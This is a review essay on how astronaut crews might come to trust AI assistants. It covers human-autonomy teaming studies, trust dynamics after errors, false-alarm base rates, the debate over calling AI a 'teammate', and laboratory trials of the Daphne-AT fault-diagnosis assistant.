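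The crew would perceive *agency* if the assistant began working out which systems to shut down before anyone asked. They would perceive *benevolence* if they believed it was acting for their good, perhaps because it proposed keeping the cabin air running and shutting down the space agency's experiments. *Task interdependence* means that each party needs the other. The assistant can sort 30 alarms at once but cannot turn a valve with a wrench, so task interdependence would be strong whether or not the crew liked the assistant.

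*Richness of communication* is how much the crew and the machine can exchange. An assistant that can explain a diagnosis, accept a correction and answer a follow-up question communicates much more richly than an alarm light. *Relationship-building* is contact unrelated to the task, such as asking about an astronaut's daughter. An assistant that speaks only when something breaks would rate poorly on relationship-building, though some astronauts would prefer such an assistant.

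The last facet, a *synchronised mental model*, is a shared picture of the situation and of who is doing what. If two astronauts are restarting the pump, the assistant should attribute a drop in power to their work and not report it as a new fault. It should also track which of them is holding a tool and can't look at a screen.

Designers can fairly easily help an assistant build relationships with a crew by giving it a warm voice and having it remember names. A mental model synchronised with the crew's is much harder to build, and it matters more in an emergency. A crew might therefore see a chatty assistant as a teammate for months and discover only when something goes wrong that it cannot follow what they are doing.

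*Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency-response exercise. People's sense that their team thought together did not predict how well the team performed. The mixed teams outperformed the all-human ones.

### The synthetic pilot

The most thorough test of a machine in a small crew took place in a drone simulator in Arizona. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which three people fly a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot agrees a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer tells both of them whether the picture is good. They communicate by text chat, and a late message can spoil the shot.

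The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to take the pilot's place, using ACT-R, a computer model of how people perceive, remember and act. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could handle misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple simulated partners it scored 889, while human pilots in the later experiment averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless predicted that it would do better on its own than in a team. They expected it to ask for and send information at the wrong moments, give teammates little back-up and interrupt badly.

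McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, then compared thirty crews. Ten had the program as pilot, ten had an ordinary volunteer, and ten had a trained experimenter who was good at coordinating. All the other crew members were volunteers. Crews with the program matched those with a volunteer pilot on overall mission score but handled individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the trained experimenter did best.

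The program flew competently and answered questions, but it rarely told its teammates what they needed before they asked. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that covers this research, notes that mixed crews score lower on shared awareness of unexpected events, and attributes this to the synthetic member's failure to anticipate and coordinate. Cooke has since written that the people in these crews picked up the habit and began to volunteer less information too. One poor communicator can apparently make everyone communicate worse, which is a serious risk in a crew of four.

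The program predates modern language models, which would easily interpret the chat messages. But anticipating a teammate's needs takes more than fluent language. The pilot has to notice that the photographer will need an altitude in a minute, and send it without sending her too many messages.

Part of the difficulty may come from what people expect of a machine. Demir, McNeese and Cooke, in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, told some crews that their pilot was synthetic and others that he was a person in another location. The pilot was human in both cases, but the crews who believed he was human did better. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* used a similar deception with 46 all-human teams and found differences in how members talked about their teammates afterwards. People seem to coordinate differently with a partner they believe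 to be a machine, whatever its skill. A space agency could let crews train with the assistant for long enough to judge it from experience instead.

### Language models at work

Studies of language-model teammates from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve office work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it and reported more positive emotions. This is good evidence that AI can do some of a colleague's work, but weaker evidence that people regarded it as a colleague, since a good spreadsheet might have had the same effects on performance and mood.

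Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner sent far more messages overall but 23 percent fewer social ones, and produced more per person. The loss of small talk may matter more in a closed cabin, where it helps a crew stay on good terms. An assistant that takes over routine conversations about work may leave crew members with fewer occasions for it.

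*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes knowledge workers whose relationship with an AI system shifts as they use it, often without their noticing. Alexander Gerst's relationship with CIMON shifted in much the same way during their session. A questionnaire that asks an astronaut whether the assistant is a teammate or a tool may therefore record only how she saw it at that moment.

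### Tools that people mourn

Bomb-disposal teams depend on robots and know they may have to sacrifice them. For her doctoral research at the University of Washington, completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the armed forces. They inspected and disarmed explosives with remote-controlled robots that did not look like people or animals and did not hold conversations.

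Carpenter's interviewees called the robots tools, but many also named them, often after celebrities, wives or girlfriends, and some painted the name on the side. When an explosion destroyed a robot, they were first angry at losing expensive equipment. But some also felt a sense of loss, spoke of the "poor little guy" or said they had held a funeral for it. Operators also described the robot as an extension of themselves, and could tell which colleague was controlling it from the way it moved.

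People can therefore grow fond of a machine that has no voice, face or apparent intentions. Shared danger and long use may be enough, so the steps from social signal to expectation are one route among several. In these cases the crew chose the name, and a name that operators give a robot after months of work is better evidence of their attachment than one the manufacturer chose.

The interviewees said their feelings did not affect whether they sent a robot into danger, but Carpenter worried that attachment might one day make someone hesitate. Interviews can't settle this, because people whose profession puts human life first have every reason to say they would never hesitate over a machine. They may be right, but to test it, researchers would have to compare their decisions about familiar and unfamiliar robots.

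People can still see a robot as a companion when it needs repair. Joel Garreau reported in the *Washington Post* in 2007 that a technician in Iraq had brought the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop. He wanted Scooby-Doo back rather than a new robot, although any other robot of that model would have done the same job.

An AI crewmate's individuality would lie mainly in what it remembered about the crew. If a fault forced engineers to restore last month's version, the assistant would have the same voice but wouldn't remember any quarrel, joke or promise from the past four weeks. An update from Earth could change its manner overnight, and the same software might be running on four tablets at once. All this would probably remind a crew that they were dealing with a machine, but it might instead produce something like the technician's reaction. Carpenter's robots had no memories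 to lose, so we can't tell from her findings which would happen.

### Human-like agents and bad advice

Attachment matters to safety if it keeps people relying on a machine that has begun to fail. Ewart de Visser and colleagues tested a similar idea in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Almost human* (2016). Participants tried to work out a pattern in a series of numbers, with advice from a computer, a computer-generated character or a human. The advice was reliable at first and steadily became less so.

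As the advice got worse, people's trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, and the difference was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. When the researchers added human-like attempts to repair trust, such as an apology, the differences between the advisers largely disappeared, so a plain computer could get much of the benefit by responding to a mistake as a person would.

De Visser and colleagues call this resistance to losing trust "trust resilience". It can be useful, since a crew that abandons a usually reliable assistant after a single error loses a valuable adviser. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so the participants who lost trust in the plain computer were responding to the evidence, while those who kept trusting the human-like adviser were less well calibrated.

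If the laboratory result carries over to a Mars voyage, a human face would do most to preserve a crew's trust in an assistant when uncertainty was high, which is also when the crew would most need to notice that the assistant was performing worse. It may well not carry over, because the participants risked very little and had known their advisers for only a short time. An astronaut with a year's experience of one assistant might notice a change in it sooner than the participants did, but she might also be fonder of it and so more reluctant to doubt it.

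### The dispute over "teammate"

Nass himself later objected to calling robots teammates. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), he and Victoria Groom argued that members of a successful human team share mental models, trust each other and put the group's needs before their own. A robot has no needs of its own, and the robots of the time also lacked shared mental models and trust. Groom and Nass recommended designing systems in which people and robots make up for each other's weaknesses, instead of putting a robot into a role made for a person.

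The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people when they could be making better use of what computers have and people lack, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors. He says it also blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "control centers", which make it clear that people are in charge.

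Shneiderman's point about responsibility is hard to dismiss on a spacecraft, because a space agency can discipline an astronaut but not a program. An astronaut who vents the wrong tank on a program's advice is at fault for using a tool without checking it, and calling the program a teammate doesn't excuse the mistake.

Lyons and colleagues, who study how people and partly independent machines work towards a shared goal (human-autonomy teaming), agree that machines are algorithmic but place the distinction between automation and autonomy "in the eye of the human beholder". They argue that close cooperation draws on habits people evolved through foraging and fighting in groups, and that a machine that engages those habits may be able to work with people more fluently than one they operate like a lift. They also think people may speak more freely to a machine because it doesn't judge them. An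 astronaut might still worry about who would read the record of the conversation.

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue on engineering grounds that a machine's effectiveness in the world depends partly on "teaming intelligence". The synthetic pilot supports their argument, since it scored well with simulated partners but was not a good partner for people. One can accept this and still object to calling a machine a teammate, because a car's reversing alarm also sounds before the driver asks for it, and people don't call the alarm a teammate.

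Some researchers look for a category between person and tool. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) asked fellow human-factors specialists which of the two machines are, and one answered that machines can be teammates just as animals can, and that it might be better to think of them as another species. The comparison has some merit. A handler relies on a dog's sense of smell without assuming that the dog understands the mission, and knows from training what the dog is likely to miss. Users have a much harder time seeing the limits of a fluent language model, because it discusses the mission as if it understood everything.

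Groom and Nass asked whether a robot has what team membership requires, while Lyons and colleagues ask when people will respond to it as a member. Much of the dispute comes from this difference, and both sides could be right about their own question. The practical question for a space agency is what to call the machine when talking to the crew, and there is now some direct evidence on that.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) first studied 751 employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to credit it with more of a mind, and those who credited it with more of a mind trusted it more. The researchers then asked 505 students to imagine that a new AI system was joining their team, and called it either a "teammate" or a "tool". Calling it a "teammate" led the students to credit it with more ability to think and plan, and with more capacity to feel. Students who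 believed it could think and plan tended to find it more useful. But once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the word "teammate" itself made the students rate the system as less useful and less easy to work with, and made them less willing to use it.

The positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out for some of these ratings, so simply comparing the two groups would have suggested that the label had no effect. It is unclear why the word put people off, but it may have implied more than the students thought a machine could do. They were reading about an imaginary system and had no experience to correct their impression, whereas an astronaut would soon have plenty. Still, the results give an agency little reason to announce a machine as a new crew member before the crew has worked with it, as DLR did with CIMON. The researchers suggest "support" as a safer word for current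 systems.

### Property, consciousness and "The Measure of a Man"

The 1989 *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Measure of a Man", written by Melinda Snodgrass, separates three questions that are often confused in arguments about whether a machine is a teammate: whether it is property, whether it is conscious, and whether its crew treats it as a colleague. In the episode, the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to dismantle Data, an android officer on the starship *Enterprise*, to learn how to build more like him. Data doubts that Maddox can put him back together intact, and resigns from Starfleet. Maddox objects that a machine cannot resign, any more than a ship's computer could refuse a refit.

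Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer at a nearby base, first rules that Data is Starfleet's property. Captain Jean-Luc Picard challenges the ruling. Louvois has no staff, so she orders Data's friend William Riker, the first officer, to argue for Maddox. In court, Riker removes Data's hand and then switches him off. When Picard asks Maddox to define sentience, Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and Picard makes a strong case that Data has at least the first two. He also suggests that building thousands of Datas and owning them all would be slavery.

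Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he has the freedom to choose. He can therefore refuse the procedure, and he does. She does not decide whether he is conscious, a question she frames as whether he has a soul. She admits that she doesn't know whether she has one herself, and leaves him free to look for the answer. Her ruling also gives no general test, so it would do little to settle another android's case.

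The crew sees Data as a colleague long before the hearing. When he resigns, his shipmates hold a farewell party for him. Riker hates arguing against him, but Data later thanks him for it, because if Riker had refused, Louvois would have ruled for Maddox automatically. Louvois has no power over whether the crew likes Data, but if she had ruled for Maddox, he could have taken Data apart.

Outside fiction, legal status, the capacity to feel and people's attachment do not always go together. A bomb-disposal robot is property, and there is no reason to think it is conscious, but people may still hold a funeral for it. A military working dog is also property, but it almost certainly feels pain and fear, and its handler may regard it as a partner. A crew's love for its assistant is therefore not evidence that the assistant can feel, and the assistant's legal status as equipment does not predict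 how the crew will behave.

On a real ship, the legal question would be the easiest, because nothing in the current rules would stop a commander from shutting down the assistant to save power, as she might a heater. The rest of the crew might object because they needed its advice or because they would miss its company. She would have to find out which before judging how far to trust their opinion of it.

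## How competence and error change trust

The most obvious basis for a crew's opinion of an AI assistant is how often it is right, but failures usually affect that opinion more than successes do. An error that a crew member would never have made herself may affect it even more. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory participants, with a little from pilots and none from crews in space.

### The pasteurisation plant

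In 1992, more than a decade before his review with See, John Lee and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray, published an experiment on how trust changes from moment to moment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

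Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2∗R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.740(0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.062(0.210) P(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the size of the fault, and P is performance. The current trial is t, and the previous one is t−1. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) includes the last term, a(t), to cover whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

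The first term carries trust over from the previous trial. Someone who was one point more trusting last time is 0.57 points more trusting now, all else being equal. After five trials, about 6 percent of that extra point is left.

Lee and Moray coded faults in four sizes, from size 1, where the pump delivered about 15 percent more or less than the operator had set, to size 4, where it was off by about 35 percent. Each step in size immediately lowers trust by 0.74 points. The F(t−1) term adds back 40 percent of that drop on the next trial, so a fault affects later trust less than the first term alone would suggest.

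P measures how well the plant and its operator performed together, as a percentage of the best possible result. A ten-point increase in P adds 0.62 to trust. The P(t−1) term subtracts about a fifth of this on the next trial, when the good result is already part of the trust carried over.

A fault therefore lowers trust both directly and by making the output worse. A one-step increase in fault size lowers trust as much as a 12-point drop in performance, which suggests that participants did not judge the pump by its output alone.

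Suppose the plant has run at 70 percent long enough for trust to settle at 8.0. A fault of size 4 then cuts performance to 40 percent for one trial. With these invented figures, and ignoring a(t), the equation gives the following ratings.

| Trial | Fault size | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 70 | 8.0 |
| During the fault | 4 | 40 | 3.2 |
| First trial after | 0 | 70 | 6.8 |
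| Second trial after | 0 | 70 | 7.3 |
| Third trial after | 0 | 70 | 7.6 |

Most of the lost trust returns on the first good trial, and the rest takes several more. Trust may recover even when a fault continues. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that when Lee and Moray tested this, trust was lowest after six trials and then rose gradually, although the pump was still faulty. The equation allows for this if operators learn to work around the fault, because P then improves while F stays the same.

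The model has weaknesses as a guide to a crew's trust. Lee and Moray told participants to consider the plant's predictability and dependability when they rated it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this may have led participants to tie trust closely to performance. The participants were also inexperienced, and the plant ran slowly compared with a cockpit. A crew would rarely get 50 evenly spaced trials with a rating after each.

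In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators' trust, confidence in their own manual control, and individual biases together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. An astronaut who trusts an assistant may still do a job herself because she has more confidence in her own skill. Lee also found that operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. Checking takes time, but it gives operators evidence that could change their minds.

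That evidence is useful only if people can recognise good performance. Dekarske and colleagues asked 80 people to search a grid for odd-coloured circles alongside a program that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of those it had found. The program moved in neat rows in some trials, and in others it went straight to each target, a path that looked much like random wandering. People trusted more capable programs more, but an earlier analysis by the same group found that people also gave higher ratings to movements they could make sense of. A crew may trust an assistant less than it deserves if nobody aboard can follow how it reached a correct diagnosis.

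### Performance, appearance and the user

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments to estimate how strongly different factors are linked to trust in robots. A robot's performance, including its reliability and rate of false alarms, correlated with trust at 0.34, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.03 for attributes such as the robot's personality and resemblance to a person, and 0.09 for the user's characteristics.

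A correlation of 0.34 is modest. It means that differences in performance account for about 12 percent of the variation in trust. In the experiments, where researchers changed something about the robot, the person or the setting, the average effect on trust was 0.71 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the more favourable condition would report more trust than one from the other condition about 69 percent of the time.

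These figures come from very few studies. Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), from the same research programme, widened the search to all kinds of automation and found 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations.

Appearance and the user's characteristics seem to affect trust in AI more than they affected trust in robots. In 2021, Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues pooled 65 articles on trust in AI. According to McGrath and colleagues' summary of the results, performance and reliability again strongly influenced trust, but so did humanlike features, humanlike language and the user's expertise, competence, culture and gender. The length of the working relationship and the level of risk also mattered.

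The difference may arise because anyone can see whether a robot has picked up the right box, but a person who cannot check an AI system's diagnosis has to judge the system by something else, such as how it talks.

Hancock, who worked on both meta-analyses, was cautious about the second. In *Trust in AI* (2021), his workshop slides, he called rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and said human-AI teaming was perhaps one of its most neglected parts. He also warned that people could use the findings to increase trust in a malevolent system.

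A newer meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people, and lists capability among the characteristics that drive acceptance of AI. Accepting a system is weaker than trusting it, because someone may be happy to let it book a meeting but not want to depend on it in an emergency. How closely people's stated trust matches their reliance is also in question, according to recent meta-analyses cited in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

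### An alarm that is right 98 percent of the time

Even a crew that judged a machine only on its performance could reach very different verdicts from the same record. Suppose a program checks a ship's cooling system 10,000 times, and a real fault is present in 100 of those checks. The program catches 99 of the faults but also raises 198 false alarms in the 9,900 healthy checks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
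|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy system | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 297 | 9,703 | 10,000 |

The program is right in 9,801 checks, or about 98 percent. But 198 of its 297 alarms are false, so an astronaut who stops work to investigate will find nothing wrong two times out of three. The engineers who built the program and the astronaut who uses it could therefore disagree about its quality while both citing correct figures.

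Most alarms are false because real faults are rare. The program raises a false alarm on only 2 percent of healthy checks, but there are 99 times as many healthy checks as faulty ones. If faults were ten times rarer and the program were just as accurate, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. The same program would therefore seem less trustworthy on a ship with fewer faults.

If the program ran once an hour, the 10,000 checks would take almost 14 months. The crew would hear roughly five alarms a week, three or four of them false. In that time the program would miss one fault, and the crew might never find out about it. Their impression of the program would come almost entirely from its alarms.

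Ignoring the alarms would usually be a mistake. If each investigation takes an hour, the crew spends 297 hours finding 99 faults, or three hours for each. That is worthwhile if an undetected fault would cause more than three hours of work, and on a spacecraft it could destroy the ship. But people don't generally make this calculation. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A crew that did the same, investigating a random third of the alarms, would leave about 66 of the 99 detected faults unexamined.

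### False alarms and missed faults

People can rely on an alarm by acting when it sounds and by doing other work while it is silent. Human-factors researchers often call the first "compliance" and keep "reliance" for the second, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that the two are easy to confuse in studies. In the invented example, an alarm is right one time in three and silence is wrong once in 9,703 checks, so the two deserve very different levels of trust.

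False alarms mainly make people less likely to respond to alarms. Missed faults make people trust silence less, so they start to check the instruments themselves and have less time for everything else. But in a laboratory experiment published in 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms affected both how people responded to alarms and what they did when the aid was silent, while misses mainly affected what they did during silence. The aid prone to false alarms also harmed overall performance more.

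On a spacecraft, a missed fault may still be worse than a false alarm, because it can kill the crew before they can adjust their trust. A designer who sets the alarm to catch nearly every fault accepts more false alarms. The crew may then turn the alarm down or off and lose its protection.

Hobbs and Li note that pilots may turn a system off if it gives too many nuisance alerts. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system therefore made it wait until after a pilot would have pulled up. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing a collision. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) cites studies of pilots in which avoiding nuisances was a prominent factor in building trust.

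The F-16 solution suits dangers where the machine can act within a second or two. A crew has longer to respond to a failing pump, but only if the warning comes early. Early warnings tend to be less certain, so a spacecraft's designers cannot remove false alarms just by delaying the warning.

A better display could make false alarms less disruptive. If the assistant shows the pressure readings behind an alarm, an astronaut may be able to dismiss a false one in a minute instead of an hour. It could also tell her that only one in three such alarms is real, so that the next false one doesn't surprise her. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust when people knew about them beforehand. They suggest that predictability may matter as much as reliability.

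### Errors on easy tasks

People may lose more trust in a machine that misreads a simple label than in one that misdiagnoses an obscure fault. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested this with an automated aid that helped people detect targets on a screen. When the aid made mistakes on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials too. This hurt their performance, because the aid could have helped them on the difficult trials.

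People sensibly judge a machine by its easy answers, because those are the only ones they can check without help. A colleague who cannot read a thermometer is unlikely to be a good diagnostician, and people likewise expect a machine that fails at easy tasks to fail at hard ones. That inference is less reliable for machines, because the tasks that are hard for a machine may not be the ones that are hard for a person. A language model may give sound advice about a rare illness and then miscount the tablets in a photograph.

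Yang and colleagues studied the same pattern trial by trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen, first alone and then with a suggestion from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

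Participants lost slightly more trust when the aid was wrong about a picture they had recognised unaided, though this difference was statistically marginal. They gained more trust when it was right about a picture they had got wrong. So a crew may learn most about an assistant's value from problems they cannot solve alone, if they later find out the answer.

Participants also lost more trust in the aid after an error when their own final answer was wrong, although the aid had made the same kind of error either way. If an astronaut catches a bad recommendation in time, her crew may forgive the assistant too readily. They should be as worried as if she had followed it, because she may be asleep the next time the assistant makes a mistake.

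An error in one function can also reduce trust in others. Lewis and colleagues report that when one part of a plant failed, distrust spread to other functions that the same subsystem controlled, but not to independent or similar ones. This was reasonable, because functions that share a subsystem may share its faults. If an AI crewmate answers questions about pumps, medicine and schedules in a single voice, the crew may see it as a single subsystem, even if its parts are separate. A silly error about the schedule could then make the medic doubt a correct dosage.

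### Abandoning an algorithm and preferring one

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a pattern they called algorithm aversion. They asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human should make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. A cash bonus depended on the forecasts. People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. After seeing the model make mistakes, they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made larger ones.

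High expectations may explain some of this. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, so any error quickly erodes their trust. They do not expect perfection from a colleague. The pilot who thought one mistake would get the F-16 system switched off may have had this standard in mind.

The pilot's prediction can be right even though trust came back within a few trials in the pasteurisation experiment. Lee and Moray's participants kept seeing how the pump performed, whereas a pilot who has switched a system off gets no new evidence about it, so P in the equation stops changing. Raeth and Reising quote the researcher Victor Riley's suggestion that pilots may switch failed automation off quickly and be slower to turn it on again after it recovers. Lewis and colleagues also report that people take longer to return to automation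 when the risk is high. After a serious error, a crew might therefore do better to keep an assistant running but not act on its advice than to shut it down.

People sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave participants numerical advice on questions such as a stranger's weight or a song's position in the charts. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation".

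The main difference is probably what participants had seen. Those in the appreciation experiments had no record of the algorithm's errors, while aversion appeared when people watched it fail. The studies also differed in what participants could choose instead of the algorithm. Algorithm appreciation weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and an astronaut will often face that choice. She may trust an unfamiliar assistant too much at first, then too little after its first visible mistake. Telling her its error rate before the voyage should help with both problems. An apology after a mistake may restore her trust, but she still will not know how often the error will recur.

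Experts can trust automated systems too little or too much. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Lewis and colleagues, however, cite work in which skilled specialists put misplaced trust in diagnostic programs, and safety reports in which pilots blamed a failure to monitor an autopilot on excessive trust in it.

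Raeth and Reising tried to add pilots' experience to Lee and Moray's equation. They assumed that an experienced pilot considers a longer stretch of the machine's history, while a novice reacts mainly to what has just happened. In a simulated mission with seven faults, the novice's trust fell to 14 percent of its maximum and the experienced pilot's to 19 percent, but the novice's recovered much sooner. No pilots took part, so these figures only show what the assumption implies. The result suggests testing whether astronauts are slow to give up on a good assistant and equally slow to believe that a repaired one is working.

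### How one opinion spreads through a crew

One crew member may see an AI's error that the others only hear about. Yaohui Guo, X. Jessie Yang and Cong Shi studied this in 2023 with 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with the help of two drones. Their model of trust included both what each person saw and what they learned from their partner, and it predicted people's trust better than a baseline model.

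Second-hand evidence is useful because nobody can watch an assistant all day, but it can make a small amount of evidence look like a lot. In the alarm example, there is about a 30 percent chance that the first three alarms an astronaut investigates will all be false. If she then tells her three crewmates that the alarm is useless and they believe her, a psychologist who surveyed the crew would find that all four agree, even though their opinions rest on the same three alarms.

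Moods, as well as opinions, may spread through a team. Nguyen and colleagues draw on a theory that when an event in the team provokes a feeling in one member, others pick up on it, and the team develops a shared emotional tone that affects trust. In their exploratory analysis of messages from human-AI teams, hopeful messages tended to go with more trust in the AI's recommendations. Messages that offered suggestions tended to go with less trust and poorer coordination. The second result is hard to interpret because people may offer more suggestions when the work is already going badly.

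A shared mood is a particular problem on a spacecraft because the crew has no one else aboard to ask. Even with a long delay, controllers on Earth could help by keeping a count of true and false alarms for the whole voyage and sending it to everyone aboard, so that a crew member could compare her bad week with the other 50. Crew members could also write down their own ratings of the assistant before discussing it, because if the commander speaks first, the rest may report her opinion instead of their own.

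### Ninety-nine percent reliable at what?

In the 2025 survey of professional and analog astronauts, respondents wanted an AI system to be 99 percent reliable. This standard is less demanding than it sounds. In the cooling system example, a program that never raised an alarm would meet it by being right in 9,900 of the 10,000 checks, yet would miss every fault. The far more useful program in that example would fail the standard.

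Even 99 percent accuracy may be too low for a complicated emergency. Parisi and colleagues expect a failed cooling loop on a Mars ship to set off about 30 alarms. If an assistant interpreted each alarm correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have a 26 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. Aviation regulators require much higher reliability where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Hobbs and Li put the standard for civil avionics at around one catastrophic fault in a billion, which engineers usually count per hour of flight.

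The best-known measurements of current AI systems come from METR, a research organisation that tests what they can do without help. It measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about 3 hours at 80 percent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published newer figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not regard them as robust.

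METR does not report a horizon at 99 percent success. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Extending that curve from the two Mythos figures gives a horizon of about four minutes at 99 percent, but this is a rough estimate far outside the range METR measured. Still, the horizon falls sharply, from 16 hours to 3, when the user wants success 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

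The METR tasks are also mostly software tasks, which a computer can attempt many times and score automatically. The model could be better or worse at diagnosing a pump from a few sensors that may be faulty. A crew could also catch and correct some errors, while METR's systems work alone. Tests of assistants designed for spacecraft faults, such as Daphne-AT, are therefore a more direct guide, even if they cover fewer cases.

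A crew could not easily confirm for themselves that an AI assistant was 99 percent reliable. They would have to see about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. An assistant might answer 300 questions about checklists in a month, but a crew is very unlikely to see 300 pump failures on which to test it.

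## What trials of spaceflight assistants have measured

Real life-support failures are rare, so researchers stage them to test assistants. The most thorough of these tests have been of Daphne-AT (short for "anomaly treatment"), a program that detects and diagnoses life-support faults and recommends repairs. Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University built it with NASA funding, and the astronaut Bonnie Dunbar is one of the researchers. Students tested it first, then professionals living in a simulated spacecraft, but nobody has used it in space.

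### From alert to repair

Daphne-AT continuously receives readings for gases in a habitat, such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants, and checks whether each is within its normal range, according to Texas A&M Engineering. If carbon dioxide rises past its limit, for example, the program alerts the crew.

An astronaut then looks at the program's diagnosis. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes the main source for this diagnosis as a knowledge graph, a database that links each component to the faults it can have and each fault to the procedure for fixing it. Its several hundred entries and links come largely from NASA's procedures. If the readings fit a failure of the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air, Daphne-AT names that fault and shows the steps for fixing it. The astronaut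 does the repair by hand and watches for the carbon dioxide reading to fall.

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of readings that fit two causes equally well, a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by looking at the filter, but the first version of Daphne-AT could not take in what she saw, so she had to weigh the program's evidence against her own without its help. The team planned a version that would ask her to look and then revise its diagnosis.

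The first version was also meant to let users ask questions in ordinary language. The researchers dropped this feature when they took Daphne-AT to the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat for simulated space missions at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Speech recognition was much worse there than in the laboratory, probably because of the echo. The program also needed instructions for distinguishing "two", "to" and "too", and people handling hardware needed a hands-free way to call it.

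The best-tested assistant for spacecraft faults was used through a screen and did not converse with its HERA crews. This makes it closer to equipment than to an AI crewmate, so the results below provide little evidence about machines that talk.

### Twelve students and ten faults

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested the assistant with 12 graduate students from one university, whose average age was about 25, after a pilot study with five people. The students worked in a 3D computer model of the HERA habitat and followed the same repair procedures as HERA crews. Under time pressure, each student tackled five faults with Daphne-AT in one session and five without it in another.

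| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

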